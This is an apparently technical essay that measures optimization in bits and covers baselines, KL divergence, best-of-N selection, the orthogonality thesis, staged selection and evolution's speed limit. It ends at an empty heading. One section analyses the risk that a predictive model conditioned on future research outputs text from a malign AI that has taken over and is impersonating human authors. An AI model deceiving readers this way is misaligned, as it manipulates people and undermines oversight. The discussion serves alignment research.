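Random strings are a poor baseline for measuring a model's grasp of a subject because almost none of them are language. Suppose 2^700 of the 1,000-bit strings are grammatical English and every acceptable answer is among them. Picking a grammatical string at random then succeeds with probability 2^(−100), so 300 of the model's 390 bits are for spelling and grammar. Any competent language model supplies those 300 bits on every question. A better baseline for measuring the model's grasp of wool would be random grammatical text, or a model that writes well but was not trained on any text about cleaning.

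People who give little credit for obvious solutions are also choosing a baseline, one that already includes a good deal of intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that this is one reason people said AI had made no progress. A program that did worse than the obvious solution looked stupid to them, even though it did far better than a random noise generator.

The uniform baseline also depends on how answers are encoded. If a file format stores each answer with 1,000 check bits computed from its text, only 2^600 of the 2^2000 possible files are acceptable, and the generator's contribution rises to 1,390 bits for the same sentences. If answers can be any length, no uniform distribution over them exists.

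Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer handle unbounded cases by using as the baseline the distribution with the most entropy that satisfies a constraint such as a given average. If they don't know the constraint's value, they use the one that makes the target most probable, which gives a lower limit on the bits. For a process such as evolution, they suggest a different baseline, the long-run distribution the process would reach with no external input. They also apply the method to the constants of physics, asking how improbable it is that a constant falls in the range that permits life. Nobody can observe how often universes get other constants, so that answer depends almost entirely on the assumed baseline.

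A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement can count as very different numbers of bits depending on the surroundings. For a language model, the surroundings include the prompt. The earlier model with a safe's 30-bit combination in its prompt supplies 30 bits measured from random guessing, but none measured from a program that copies the prompt. Another commenter suggests using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, so that the count doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This gives more weight to simple strings, but the lengths still depend on the choice of programming language, which could change the count considerably for answers as short as 1,000 bits.

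Proposal bits also don't measure the effort of building the generator. The model supplies 390 bits on this question and perhaps as many on the next, although its developers trained it only once. Yudkowsky makes this point about Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers made a one-time effort, but the program had to optimize each game separately.

The most useful baseline for comparing the generator with the selector is therefore a generator that someone could have used instead. Comparing the whole system with random strings shows that it is extraordinarily far from chance, but random strings are not a real alternative for anyone choosing between more training and more sampling.

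### Why the KL divergences don't add up

KL divergence doesn't require a target set, so it might seem a simpler way to do this accounting. But the divergence of q from u isn't the sum of the divergences for the two steps. The full equation is

KL(q‖u) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖u) + Σ (q(y) − p(y)) · log( p(y)/u(y) ).

The last sum, the cross term, appears because KL(p‖u) averages log(p/u) over the generator's outputs, whereas the total requires its average over the selected outputs. The cross term is positive if selection favors outputs that the generator already makes much more likely than the baseline does.

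The cross term can be very large. Suppose the model in the example writes a random acceptable string one time in 1,000 and a random unacceptable string otherwise. Its divergence from random strings is only 0.39 bits, because the 390-bit increase in log probability applies to one output in 1,000. With a pass/fail scorer and random tie-breaking, the best-of-1,000 distribution diverges from the model by 5.35 bits but from random strings by 252 bits, and 246 of those bits come from the cross term.

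So best-of-1,000 has increased the divergence from random strings by more than 251 bits, although it can move the distribution at most 9.97 bits from the model. The bound still holds. Selection made acceptable answers 632 times as common, but the generator had already made each of them about 2^390 times as likely as under the uniform baseline. Someone who measured only the divergence from random strings, before and after selection, would wrongly attribute the generator's contribution to selection.

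The cross term can also be negative. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the scorer gives "no" the higher score. Best-of-7 then returns "no" 52% of the time. The model's divergence from a fair coin is 0.53 bits. Selection moves the distribution 0.81 bits from the model, but the result is only about 0.001 bits from a fair coin, because selection almost cancels the model's bias toward "yes".

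The divergences add if log(p/u) has the same average before and after selection. One example is a generator that picks uniformly among grammatical strings, since log(p/u) is then the same for every string it can produce. Real language models assign some sentences vastly higher probabilities than others, so in general only the target-set version is additive.

### Wentworth on imitating people

Conditioning a model can replace selecting among its samples. In the ideal case, asking the model to continue a given opening has the same effect as drawing texts until one begins with that opening. If the condition has probability s, this is equivalent to log₂(1/s) bits of selection. The texts that satisfy the condition keep their relative probabilities, so the result depends on which kind of text is most common among them.

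Wentworth has used this to argue that imitating humans can supply only a limited number of bits of optimization. He was considering a plan to make advanced AI safe by having a language model predict what safety researchers will write decades from now, so that people can read it today. The plan is appealing because the imitated researchers should do about as well as the real ones, and sooner. But suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 32 to humanity surviving advanced AI. Humanity then needs 5 bits of optimization, and Wentworth argues that the more bits it needs, the less likely imitation is to provide them.

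One of his examples is asking a model for an essay he would write in 2050. If the model predicts that an AI will have taken over by then, the most likely author of such an essay is that AI, impersonating him to influence readers. Asking for an essay from the near future is safer but yields less new material.

One could try to alter the model's internals so that it assumes no takeover. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is about one in a million, or 20 bits, Wentworth expects that most of that probability would belong to bizarre events, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that stops AI development. Very few of those worlds would contain researchers working in peace for decades, so one would have to specify the desired world in much more detail than "no takeover".

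Wentworth also treats the number of bits as a direct measure of how far the model must extrapolate from its training data. The model repeats what people already know if it extrapolates too little, but may predict the AI's writing if it extrapolates too well. He still thinks people should try the plan in an emergency, starting with the near future and reading each result before asking for more.

Training on human writing supplies many proposal bits, measured relative to random text. But farther into the tail of the proposal distribution, where outputs are rarer and better, the most likely author may no longer be human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a program.

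### Unlikely conditions that demand little

A commenter replied to Wentworth that the improbability of a condition differs from the amount of optimization it requires from the model. Suppose a condition specifies rain or sun for each of thirty days, with both equally likely each day. The condition has 30 bits of improbability, but so does every other pattern, and the model needs no special ability to continue from this one. The commenter suggested that such conditions could be useful. For example, specifying weather that affects turnout in key districts might help elect politicians who favor strict regulation of AI. This could make a dangerous AI less likely in the predicted world without requiring exceptional ability from the model.

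The commenter also saw a risk that a model might predict a world in which an AI is controlling the weather, because the weather is suspiciously convenient. Ten coins in a row all showing heads has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if they fell by chance, but is much more likely if somebody arranged them.

Bayes' rule can settle much of this disagreement. Let m be the probability the model gives to a malign superintelligence, a hostile AI far more capable than people, already existing. Let a be the probability that the condition comes true if there is one, and s the probability that it comes true otherwise. After conditioning, the odds that such an AI exists are

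m·a : (1 − m)·s.

Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that a is close to 1, because a sufficiently capable AI could foresee what people would ask for and arrange for it to happen. The probability m then sets a floor on how unlikely a condition can safely be. If m is one in a million, the chance that the output comes from a world with such an AI is 0.1% for a 10-bit condition, about 50% for a 20-bit condition, and 99.9% for a 30-bit condition. The relevant m is the model's own estimate, which they warn could be high because of uncertainty about what other laboratories have built.

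For a weather pattern that an AI would have no reason to bring about, a and s are both 2^(−30), so they cancel and the risk stays at one in a million. The reply is therefore right about conditions that are equally unlikely with and without a hostile AI. Wentworth's concern applies to conditions that a capable AI could satisfy much more easily than people could. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a complete solution to AI safety appearing within a year. The election weather is an intermediate case, since a hostile AI might want to influence elections but would probably not want stricter regulation.

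The assumption that a is close to 1 matters a great deal. James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) also makes it, and Adam Jermyn commented there on how much the argument depends on it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor falls if the AI is less able to produce the required observations. If a were 1 in 1,000, the risk would reach 50% at about 30 bits of improbability in the condition, instead of 20.

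They also discuss staying above the floor by dividing research into parts and requesting each one separately. With m at one in a million and a close to 1, three separate 10-bit conditions carry a total risk of about 0.3%, compared with 99.9% for a single 30-bit condition. Feeding the result of one prediction into the next would lose this advantage, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than one that takes a year. The risk also builds up over runs. If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of returning a hostile AI's text, one should expect such a text after about 1,000 runs. The method therefore works for research that people can split into short pieces, but not for problems that need decades of continuous work.

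## How many different goals one proposal distribution can serve

The 390 bits in the earlier example were measured against a single target set. The same model could contribute no bits toward a different target. This matters for the orthogonality thesis because a common argument for it relies on attaching any goal to the same goal-neutral predictor.

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, states the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on one beach as its only final goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents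 can exist with almost any goal. It excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong's construction starts with an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given action. An AI of ordinary human ability with some goal G asks the oracle about the results of different actions and takes the one that best achieves G. Armstrong concludes that the combination is a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that such an oracle is possible.

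In best-of-N terms, the human-level AI is the generator, and the oracle and the goal together make a perfect scorer. If the AI thinks of 1,000 actions, choosing among them with the oracle can make success at most 1,000 times as likely as picking one at random would. That can help a lot. Perfect foresight about whether a share will rise adds at most one bit to each decision to buy or sell, yet it would soon make an investor rich. But the oracle won't lead to a working fusion reactor unless one of the 1,000 ideas is a design for one.

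Armstrong also describes the reverse arrangement, in which a superintelligence acts and a large committee of human-level AIs devoted to G checks its actions. He considers whether the superintelligence could trick the committee. Even if it could not, the committee could approve only what the superintelligence proposed, and a superintelligence built for another purpose might almost never propose anything that serves G.

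The objection to both constructions is that much of the competence lies in the proposal distribution, which may favor some goals over others. Two results show how much selection can compensate for that bias.

### A million goals and a thousand draws

Suppose there are M goals and no output achieves more than one of them. For example, each goal could be to write a particular six-digit number from 000000 to 999999, which gives a million goals. The generator draws N candidates without access to the goal, and then a selector with access to it picks one.

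Write Tᵢ for the target set of goal i. As before, no selector can succeed at goal i with probability above N·p(Tᵢ). Averaging over the goals gives

average success ≤ (1/M) · Σ N·p(Tᵢ) ≤ N/M.

The last step holds because the target sets don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. With 1,000 draws and a million goals, the average success rate is at most 0.1%.

Counting gives the same result. Each candidate achieves at most one goal, so a batch of N candidates contains a success for at most N of the M goals. Even 1,000 carefully chosen numbers leave out at least 999,000 others. The draws don't need to be independent or come from the same distribution, but the generator must produce them without information about the goal.

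With independent draws, some candidates repeat, and the limit falls slightly to 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N. A generator reaches this limit by giving every goal the same probability. Even then, an average success rate of 50% takes about 693,000 draws.

A generator can instead do well on a few goals and fail on the rest. If it produces each of 1,000 numbers with probability 1/1,000, selecting among 1,000 draws succeeds 63% of the time for each of those numbers and never for any other. Its average success rate over the million goals is 0.063%, lower than the even generator's, but it is far more useful to anyone who wants one of those 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 independent draws, at most 1,443 of the million goals can have a success rate of 50% or more, no matter how a generator spreads its probability.

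The counting proof also covers goals that overlap or differ in frequency. If one output can achieve up to k goals, the limit on average success rises to k·N/M. If some goals are more common than others, the limit is the combined share of requests for the N most common goals. For example, if the 1,000 most common goals make up 40% of requests, 1,000 draws could serve up to 40% of requests.

### What the output reveals about the goal

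Many goals can be met to different degrees, so a second result bounds information instead of success. If the goal is random and the generator's proposals are independent of it, the selected output carries at most log N nats of information about the goal.

The reason is the same as for the chosen training run and its verifier. The batch contains no information about the goal, because the generator produced it independently of the goal, and the selector's choice is only a number from 1 to N.

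For independent draws, the limit is again slightly lower. Write q_g for the distribution of outputs when the goal is g, and q̄ for the average of these distributions over all goals. Splitting log(q_g/p) into log(q_g/q̄) + log(q̄/p) and averaging gives

average of KL(q_g‖p) = I(G; Y) + KL(q̄‖p),

where I(G; Y) is the mutual information between the goal G and the output Y. The left side is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, and KL(q̄‖p) is never negative, so the mutual information is also at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For 1,000 draws that is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. Picking out one of a million equally likely goals takes 19.9 bits.

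The six-digit numbers illustrate what 8.5 bits of selection can achieve. Suppose the generator writes random numbers and the scorer rewards closeness to the desired number, treating 999999 and 000000 as neighbors. The best of 1,000 draws is then about 500 away from the desired number on average. An observer who sees that draw learns roughly the first three digits of the desired number and almost nothing about the last three. If the scorer only reports right or wrong, the output carries less than 0.01 bits of information about the desired number, because it is nearly always a random wrong number.

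The information limit covers more cases than N/M, but it is much weaker where both apply. A system that wrote the desired number 40% of the time and a random number otherwise would reveal about 7 bits, which is within the limit of 8.5, but selecting among 1,000 draws can't come near 40%. As with the one-in-a-billion answer earlier, counting candidates rules out a large increase in the probability of something rare, which an average over logarithms would allow.

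### How this differs from the no-free-lunch theorems

The N/M limit resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready introduced for search in the 1990s. The original result is that every black-box search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions on a fixed search space (McDermott, 2019, *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*). A black-box method uses only the scores of the outputs it has already tried, and the theorem assumes that it never tries the same output twice.

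If every way of assigning scores to outputs counts equally, the scores seen so far carry no information about the untested outputs. The next score has the same distribution whichever untested output a method tries. Hill climbing, which moves toward higher scores, therefore does no better on average than a method that moves toward lower ones.

A sharper version needs far fewer functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's scores among the outputs always gives another function in the set. Take strings of three bits, scored by how many bits match a hidden string. The eight strings get the scores 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and only eight of the 1,120 ways to assign those scores correspond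 to a hidden string. Flipping one bit at a time and keeping the improvements works well on those eight, but it has no advantage on average across all 1,120.

The two kinds of result coincide when each of M outputs is the only success for one of M goals, as with the six-digit numbers. Such a set of goals is closed under permutation, so every method that never repeats an output finds the target within N tries for exactly N of the M goals.

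The N/M result differs from a no-free-lunch theorem in other ways. A no-free-lunch theorem states that methods perform equally, and it requires a set of problems that is closed under permutation. The N/M result gives only an upper limit, but it holds for any list of mutually exclusive goals. The goals' target sets can differ in size and have any structure, and most outputs can belong to none of them. Montañez's result also does not require closure under permutation, but it concerns all target sets of a given size, whereas the N/M result applies to any mutually exclusive goals one chooses to list.

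McDermott argues that researchers can usually ignore no-free-lunch theorems, because the set of problems people care about isn't closed under permutation. Most functions on a large search space are as patternless as white noise, and nobody needs to optimize them. Existing search methods may already suit the structured problems that remain. This criticism doesn't affect the N/M limit, which doesn't rely on patternless functions. The limit depends on whether real goals are mutually exclusive and whether the generator has no information about them.

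Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the uneven distribution of real problems helps a method only if the method does well on the common ones. This is because its overall performance is the sum of how well it does on each problem, weighted by how often that problem comes up. Similarly, a generator's average performance depends on whether it favors the goals people actually have.

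Unlike many no-free-lunch arguments, the N/M limit also assumes that the selector has a scorer that already recognizes success. *Odds Law* (2026) concerns strategies built from repeated calls to basic problem solvers, for example by voting or by splitting a problem into parts. Such strategies are no more reliable than a single call when averaged uniformly over all families of problems. With a perfect scorer, however, best-of-N is better than a single draw at every goal that the generator achieves sometimes but not always.

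The proposal distribution matters even more when the scorer can test only part of an answer. Suppose each candidate is a program that should answer yes or no correctly on 1,000 inputs, and the scorer knows the right answers to ten of them. If the programs answer at random, about one in 1,024 passes all ten tests, so selection from enough candidates will find one. But that program will be right on only about half of the other 990 inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that if you test random hypotheses until one does well, that hypothesis is still random wherever you haven't tested it.

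Now suppose that one program in a hundred is entirely correct and the rest answer at random. A program that passes the same ten tests is then entirely correct 91% of the time, and this improvement comes from the generator.

Wolpert compares two scientists who have the same set of favorite learning methods. One chooses the method that makes the fewest errors on held-out data, and the other chooses the one that makes the most. Averaged over all possible functions to be learned, they do equally well on new inputs. Scientists overwhelmingly prefer the first procedure, and Wolpert infers that they hold an assumption about which functions occur in the world, though nobody has written it down. Best-of-N with a test as its scorer depends on the same assumption.

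### With unlimited draws

Despite these limits, selection with enough draws can serve any goal whose target set has positive probability under the generator, because the success rate approaches 1 as N grows. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives positive probability to every text within its length limit. With a perfect scorer and no limit on draws, selecting from its outputs can therefore serve every goal that one of those texts would achieve.

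This is enough for a claim about what is possible in principle. Armstrong makes such a claim in his first argument, citing AIXI, a theoretical agent that works with any reward signal but requires infinite computing power. Best-of-N can be just as impractical, as with the earlier target that would take more than 10^90 draws.

A procedure that is impossible to carry out can still show that a possible agent exists. If the generator writes computer programs instead of plans, and some program of reasonable size is an efficient agent for goal G, then enough draws will produce that program, and it will run on ordinary hardware. Armstrong similarly imagines an AIXI-like agent that designs a smaller AI to pursue its goal in the real world. He argues that the designer doesn't have to be possible as long as the smaller AI is.

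The weak point is the premise that an efficient agent for G exists, since selection can't find one otherwise. Armstrong supports this premise separately, by listing what someone who rejects it would have to believe. They would have to believe, for example, that for some goal G, a human society would fail to build an efficient agent even with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to succeed. That seems hard to believe for a goal such as making paperclips, but the support comes from what we know about people and engineering, not from the mathematics of selection.

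Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about AI alignment, defends the stronger claim that an agent can be as tractable as its goal. Building an agent that wants paperclips should add no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get them. A generator whose proposals don't depend on the goal can't support this claim. For example, writing down a given six-digit number is trivial, but best-of-N with such a generator needs hundreds of thousands of draws for an even chance of producing it.

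### Skills that many goals share

The million numbers share only their length. Most goals people pursue have much more in common, and a generator can supply the common part without knowing which goal applies.

The model in the earlier example gave answers that met 390 of 400 requirements and met the other ten only by chance. Suppose there are 1,024 goals that share those 390 requirements, each with a different combination of the last ten bits. Every goal is 400 bits away from random strings, but the model meets each one once in 1,024 attempts on average. Selecting among 1,000 draws therefore succeeds 62% of the time, and selecting among 3,000 succeeds about 95% of the time, whichever goal the selector uses.

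| Bits specific to each goal | Number of goals | Success with 1,000 draws | Draws for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | about 100% | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 710 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.095% | 727,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 in 1.07 million | 744 million |

The table assumes that the generator always meets the shared requirements and spreads its answers evenly over the rest, so the number of shared bits doesn't appear in it. The number of ways the goals differ limits selection, however hard the goals are to achieve.

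This reply is strong when goals differ in a few broad respects. An essay for a new bridge and an essay against it need the same grammar and the same facts about traffic, and a model that writes both kinds equally often needs only one bit of selection to produce either. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect such sharing among very different final goals too, because it holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. Arbital makes the same point about science, arguing that a paperclip maximizer has as much reason as anyone else to do good research because the results will help it make paperclips. A plan's early steps can therefore serve many goals.

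Ordinary requests also contain many bits of information specific to them. A letter to a particular landlord about a broken boiler shares its tone and spelling with other letters of complaint. But a model that hasn't been given the landlord's name has to guess it, and specifying even six random letters takes about 28 bits.

The shared skill must also show up in the generator's proposals. Suppose a chess model can distinguish blunders from good moves and plays a blunder only 1% of the time. Producing a game with a blunder on each of forty moves requires the same ability, so the model contains nearly everything this goal requires. But it produces such a game with probability 10^(−80). No feasible number of complete games would include one, so selecting among them can't achieve this goal.

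### Stating the goal in the prompt

Someone who wants a particular six-digit number from a language model would ask for it in the prompt. The prompt changes the proposal distribution, so each goal has its own, and neither limit applies across goals. If the model copies the number reliably, one draw is enough for each of the million goals.

The log N bound still holds, but relative to what the model writes after reading the prompt. If there are K different prompts, the counting proof can be repeated for each. A batch drawn in response to one prompt contains successes for at most N goals, so K prompts cover at most K·N, and

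average success ≤ K·N/M.

Doubling the number of prompts therefore raises the limit as much as doubling the number of draws. Suppose the prompt gives the first three digits of a desired six-digit number and the model generates the other three at random. There are 1,000 such prompts, and selecting among 1,000 draws finds the number 63% of the time. Without the prompt, the same success rate would take about a million draws, a thousand times as many.

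The information limit also rises when the prompt describes the goal, because the output can carry whatever the prompt reveals about the goal, plus at most log N nats from selection. A single sentence in the prompt can easily provide more information about the goal than any feasible amount of selection could add.

One of Arbital's arguments for the thesis relies on this. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. But the offer would change which plans people think of. They would start thinking about steel wire and factories, instead of having their usual thoughts and choosing whichever one happened to yield the most paperclips.

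Armstrong's oracle becomes much more powerful, in the same sense, if it is asked which action would best achieve G instead of what a given action would lead to. It then has to search for good actions itself, and the human-level AI needs to supply only the goal.

If we accept this reply, the predictor is no longer neutral in the sense the construction needed. It has to turn a description of a goal into good candidates, and it may do this much better for some goals than for others. A model that writes excellent business plans for a charity might write poor candidates for a goal that no person has ever had, or refuse a goal that its developers consider harmful. Whether competence carries over to every goal depends on the model, and one would have to measure it.

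### Direct and amortized optimization

Whether a system can take on a new goal depends on how it finds its answers. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two methods. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation, as a chess program does when it examines possible continuations before each move. An amortized optimizer uses many past solutions to learn a function that maps situations directly to answers. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the computation spent on training is spread over many uses.

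Even with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would only learn exactly how solutions are distributed given its data. If the data contain no solution good enough, that distribution won't either. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The data include people's guesses about such a book, so a better model would write better imitations of those guesses. This argument applies to a model that only imitates its data. Further training that rewards correct answers can make a model write things that aren't in the data.

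A direct optimizer can change goals easily if the function that scores outcomes is separate from the world model and the planner, because one can replace that function and keep the rest. Some shortcuts also still work after the change. For example, a route planner can use straight-line distance to estimate the remaining journey to any destination.

An amortized policy has no such part to replace. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, points out that a policy trained for one reward may do very badly on another. If the system learned about the world only through that reward, it may also have ignored facts that matter for other goals, and it can't recover them later. To stay able to pursue any goal, a system must store information that is useless for its current one and give up shortcuts that work for only a few tasks. Millidge therefore expects efficient systems to be only partly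 flexible, as people are. This is better treated as a separate claim about storage and computing time than as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, as he describes it. The theorem concerns only averages over sets of problems closed under permutation.

Best-of-N is a simple combination of the two methods. The generator is amortized, and choosing among its outputs is direct optimization, which can add at most log N nats. One can replace the scorer at any time, but that retargets only the direct part. The Go program AlphaGo combines the methods more elaborately, with a learned policy that suggests promising moves and a search that examines them. Such a search can optimize much further than a single choice among complete outputs because it selects at many steps.

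### One system for all goals, or one for each

A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the familiar orthogonality thesis asserts only that for every goal there is some possible AI that would pursue it, not that a single AI can pursue every goal. Millidge makes a related distinction between orthogonality in design, where people could build a system for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime, where one system can switch between goals while it operates.

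The N/M limit applies only when one distribution serves all M goals, because its proof adds up the probabilities that this distribution gives to the M target sets. If each goal has its own generator, each generator can put all of its probability on its own target and hit it on the first draw. The limit is therefore no evidence against Bostrom's thesis. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

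The limit does weaken the construction as an argument that competence comes automatically with any objective. If the predictor is not conditioned on the goal, a feasible number of draws will serve only goals that its distribution already favors, or goals that differ by perhaps ten or twenty bits. If the predictor is conditioned on the goal, the argument is circular, because it assumes that the predictor can produce good candidates for whatever goal it is given.

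That assumption is plausible for current language models over a wide range of goals. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under their training distribution, which covers most goals a person might have. Many of these goals are harmful, so the usual warning from the orthogonality thesis, that a capable system need not be benevolent, doesn't depend on strange goals like maximizing paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to inferring that an unfriendly AI is likely because one is possible. The selection argument doesn't justify that inference either, since it doesn't address which goals developers will train into their systems.

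People still dispute whether unusual goals make a system less efficient. In the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the thesis allowed a dumb search with enormous computing power or also required high efficiency. If it required efficiency, he thought 99% confidence in it was far too high. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was too high even if the standard were only 50%, though he would then at least have called the thesis "very likely". He thought that if the thesis did fail, human values were a much more likely exception than paperclips.

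## Selecting in stages, breeding and training

Choosing once among 1,000 complete answers can add at most 5.91 nats, and each further bit takes about twice as many answers. A process that chooses many times, with each choice building on the last, can go much further with little extra effort. For example, a program can choose among possible next sentences before an answer is complete, a breeder can choose which flies reproduce in each generation, and a developer can train a model on its own best answers.

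### A hundred choices among ten

Suppose a model writes an answer in 100 steps. At each step it drafts ten possible continuations, the selector keeps one, and the model goes on from there. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, with or without selection. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each step. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Every step is a best-of-N selection with its own proposal distribution, so T steps give

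KL(q‖p) ≤ T · (log N − (N − 1)/N).

With ten candidates per step, each step contributes up to 1.40 nats, so 100 steps allow up to 140 nats. Selection among whole answers would need more than 10^61 of them to reach 140 nats. The staged method drafts 1,000 continuations, each a hundredth of an answer long, which is as much text as ten whole answers. Choosing among ten whole answers allows at most 1.40 nats.

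The protection against rare disasters disappears just as quickly, because the factors of ten multiply as they do in repeated quantilizing. After 100 steps, an answer can be up to 10^100 times as likely as it was under the model alone.

### Opening a lock

A lock with a ten-digit combination has ten billion settings. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a thief may have to try all of them. If it clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 100 in total.

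Finding either lock's combination takes 33 bits, but a try at the clicking lock provides far more information. The first try at a digit has a one in ten chance of being right, so its result provides 0.47 bits on average. The first try at the silent lock provides about 3.5 billionths of a bit, because it is almost certain to fail.

The saving therefore comes from a scorer that can judge unfinished work, which takes knowledge of how such work turns out. Judging a half-drawn bridge plan, for example, requires some understanding of which plans lead to bridges that stand, while anyone can check that a finished bridge stands. Beirami and colleagues cite an argument that a scorer for partial answers should represent the value function, which is the average final score of the answers that could follow from the partial one.

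One way to estimate the value function is to have the model finish each partial answer several times and score the results. This works if some of the finished answers are good. It doesn't work for the silent lock, because even when the first digit is right, only one random completion in a billion opens it.

Mistakes also accumulate over many stages. Suppose a scorer picks a good continuation 95% of the time at each stage, and a single bad one ruins the answer. Over 100 stages, the answer survives only 0.6% of the time. A selector that compares finished answers makes only one judgment, based on the whole of each answer.

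Blockwise best-of-N applies staged selection to language models. It drafts N blocks of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring block and repeats until the answer ends. Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most (log N − (N − 1)/N) times the average number of blocks in the selected answers, so a scorer that favors long answers also raises the limit. For a 400-token answer in blocks of 16 tokens, with four candidates per block, the bound is 15.9 nats. Selecting once among whole answers would take about 22 million candidates to reach the same bound. The blockwise bound also applies to image generators that remove noise from a picture in steps.

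In practice the saving is much smaller than these limits suggest. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller, so six candidates per block would roughly match the trade-off from 60 whole answers. That is still a large saving, but the bound applies to any movement away from the model's usual answers, whether or not it improves them.

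### Hiring people or teaching them

Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* compares selection with training as ways to get people for very hard projects. A demanding job can quickly use up the 34 bits available from testing all ten billion people on Earth. One of Wentworth's examples is genetically engineering a manticore, a mythical beast. He would want about 20 bits of skill in developmental biology and related fields alone, or one person in a million, which leaves 10,000 people. If the project also needs thirteen other independent skills, each of which half of all people have, only about one person on Earth will qualify.

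If each of the thirteen skills takes a year to learn, learning all of them takes thirteen years. Training times add up, whereas the number of people to test multiplies with each added skill. Training can also produce someone better than anyone now alive, which selection can't do however many people apply.

This advantage depends on knowing how to teach the skills, and Wentworth thinks that schools and companies mostly select for skills instead of teaching them. One explanation he offers is that a training program needs a test to find out whether it works, but an organization with such a test can use it to choose people instead. Selecting is cheaper as long as it doesn't take too many bits, and most organizations don't need many because they need people who are about as good as others in their field.

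A later reviewer of the post was less sure that training would work. In the reviewer's experience, programs meant to teach clear thinking to people working on AI risk had worked mostly by selection and had not produced many great researchers. But the reviewer thought 10% to 15% of secondary school and about half of a trade school had been useful training. Graduate schools also seem to succeed at teaching research, though not research aimed at a particular goal.

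The reviewer suggested selecting for a quality that is hard to teach and training the rest. Finding someone with twenty independent one-bit skills takes about a million candidates, but finding someone with ten of them takes about a thousand, and that person can then learn the other ten.

### Bits per generation

The effects of selection accumulate in evolution because offspring inherit traits that helped their parents survive. Without inheritance, each generation would be a new set of draws from the same distribution, and a billion years of selection would achieve no more than one generation.

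In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that this process has a speed limit. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. In mammals, selection provides roughly 1 bit per generation. The whole gene pool shares this bit, so two useful mutations that spread at the same time compete for it.

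Kimura made this argument before the post, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that an organism's genes would arise by chance, and showed that it grows in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. At the rate he considered standard, about 0.29 bits per generation, animals have gained on the order of 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

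*Selection As Noisy Channel*, an explainer that collects such results, derives the cost of spreading one gene variant. Suppose carriers have a small fitness advantage s and make up a fraction p of the population. Average fitness is then about s(1 − p) below what it would be if everyone carried the variant, and p rises by about s·p(1 − p) per generation. Dividing the loss by the rise gives 1/p. Adding this up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives a total cost of

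log(1/p₀) nats.

The advantage s cancels out, because stronger selection means more selection per generation but fewer generations. A variant that starts in one individual in a million needs 13.8 nats of selection, or 19.9 bits, to spread. This equals the KL divergence of drawing until a one-in-a-million outcome appears.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit first published in 1995. If each pair has n offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. Worden counts only information that affects bodies and behavior. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if all its members come to have blue eyes.

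Worden concludes that the human brain has gained very little new design in the past two million years compared with what it shares with other mammals. With twenty-year generations, one bit per generation over that time comes to 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. If he is right, nearly all of the brain's design was already present two million years ago, just as most of a selected answer's quality comes from the model that generated it.

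### What sex adds

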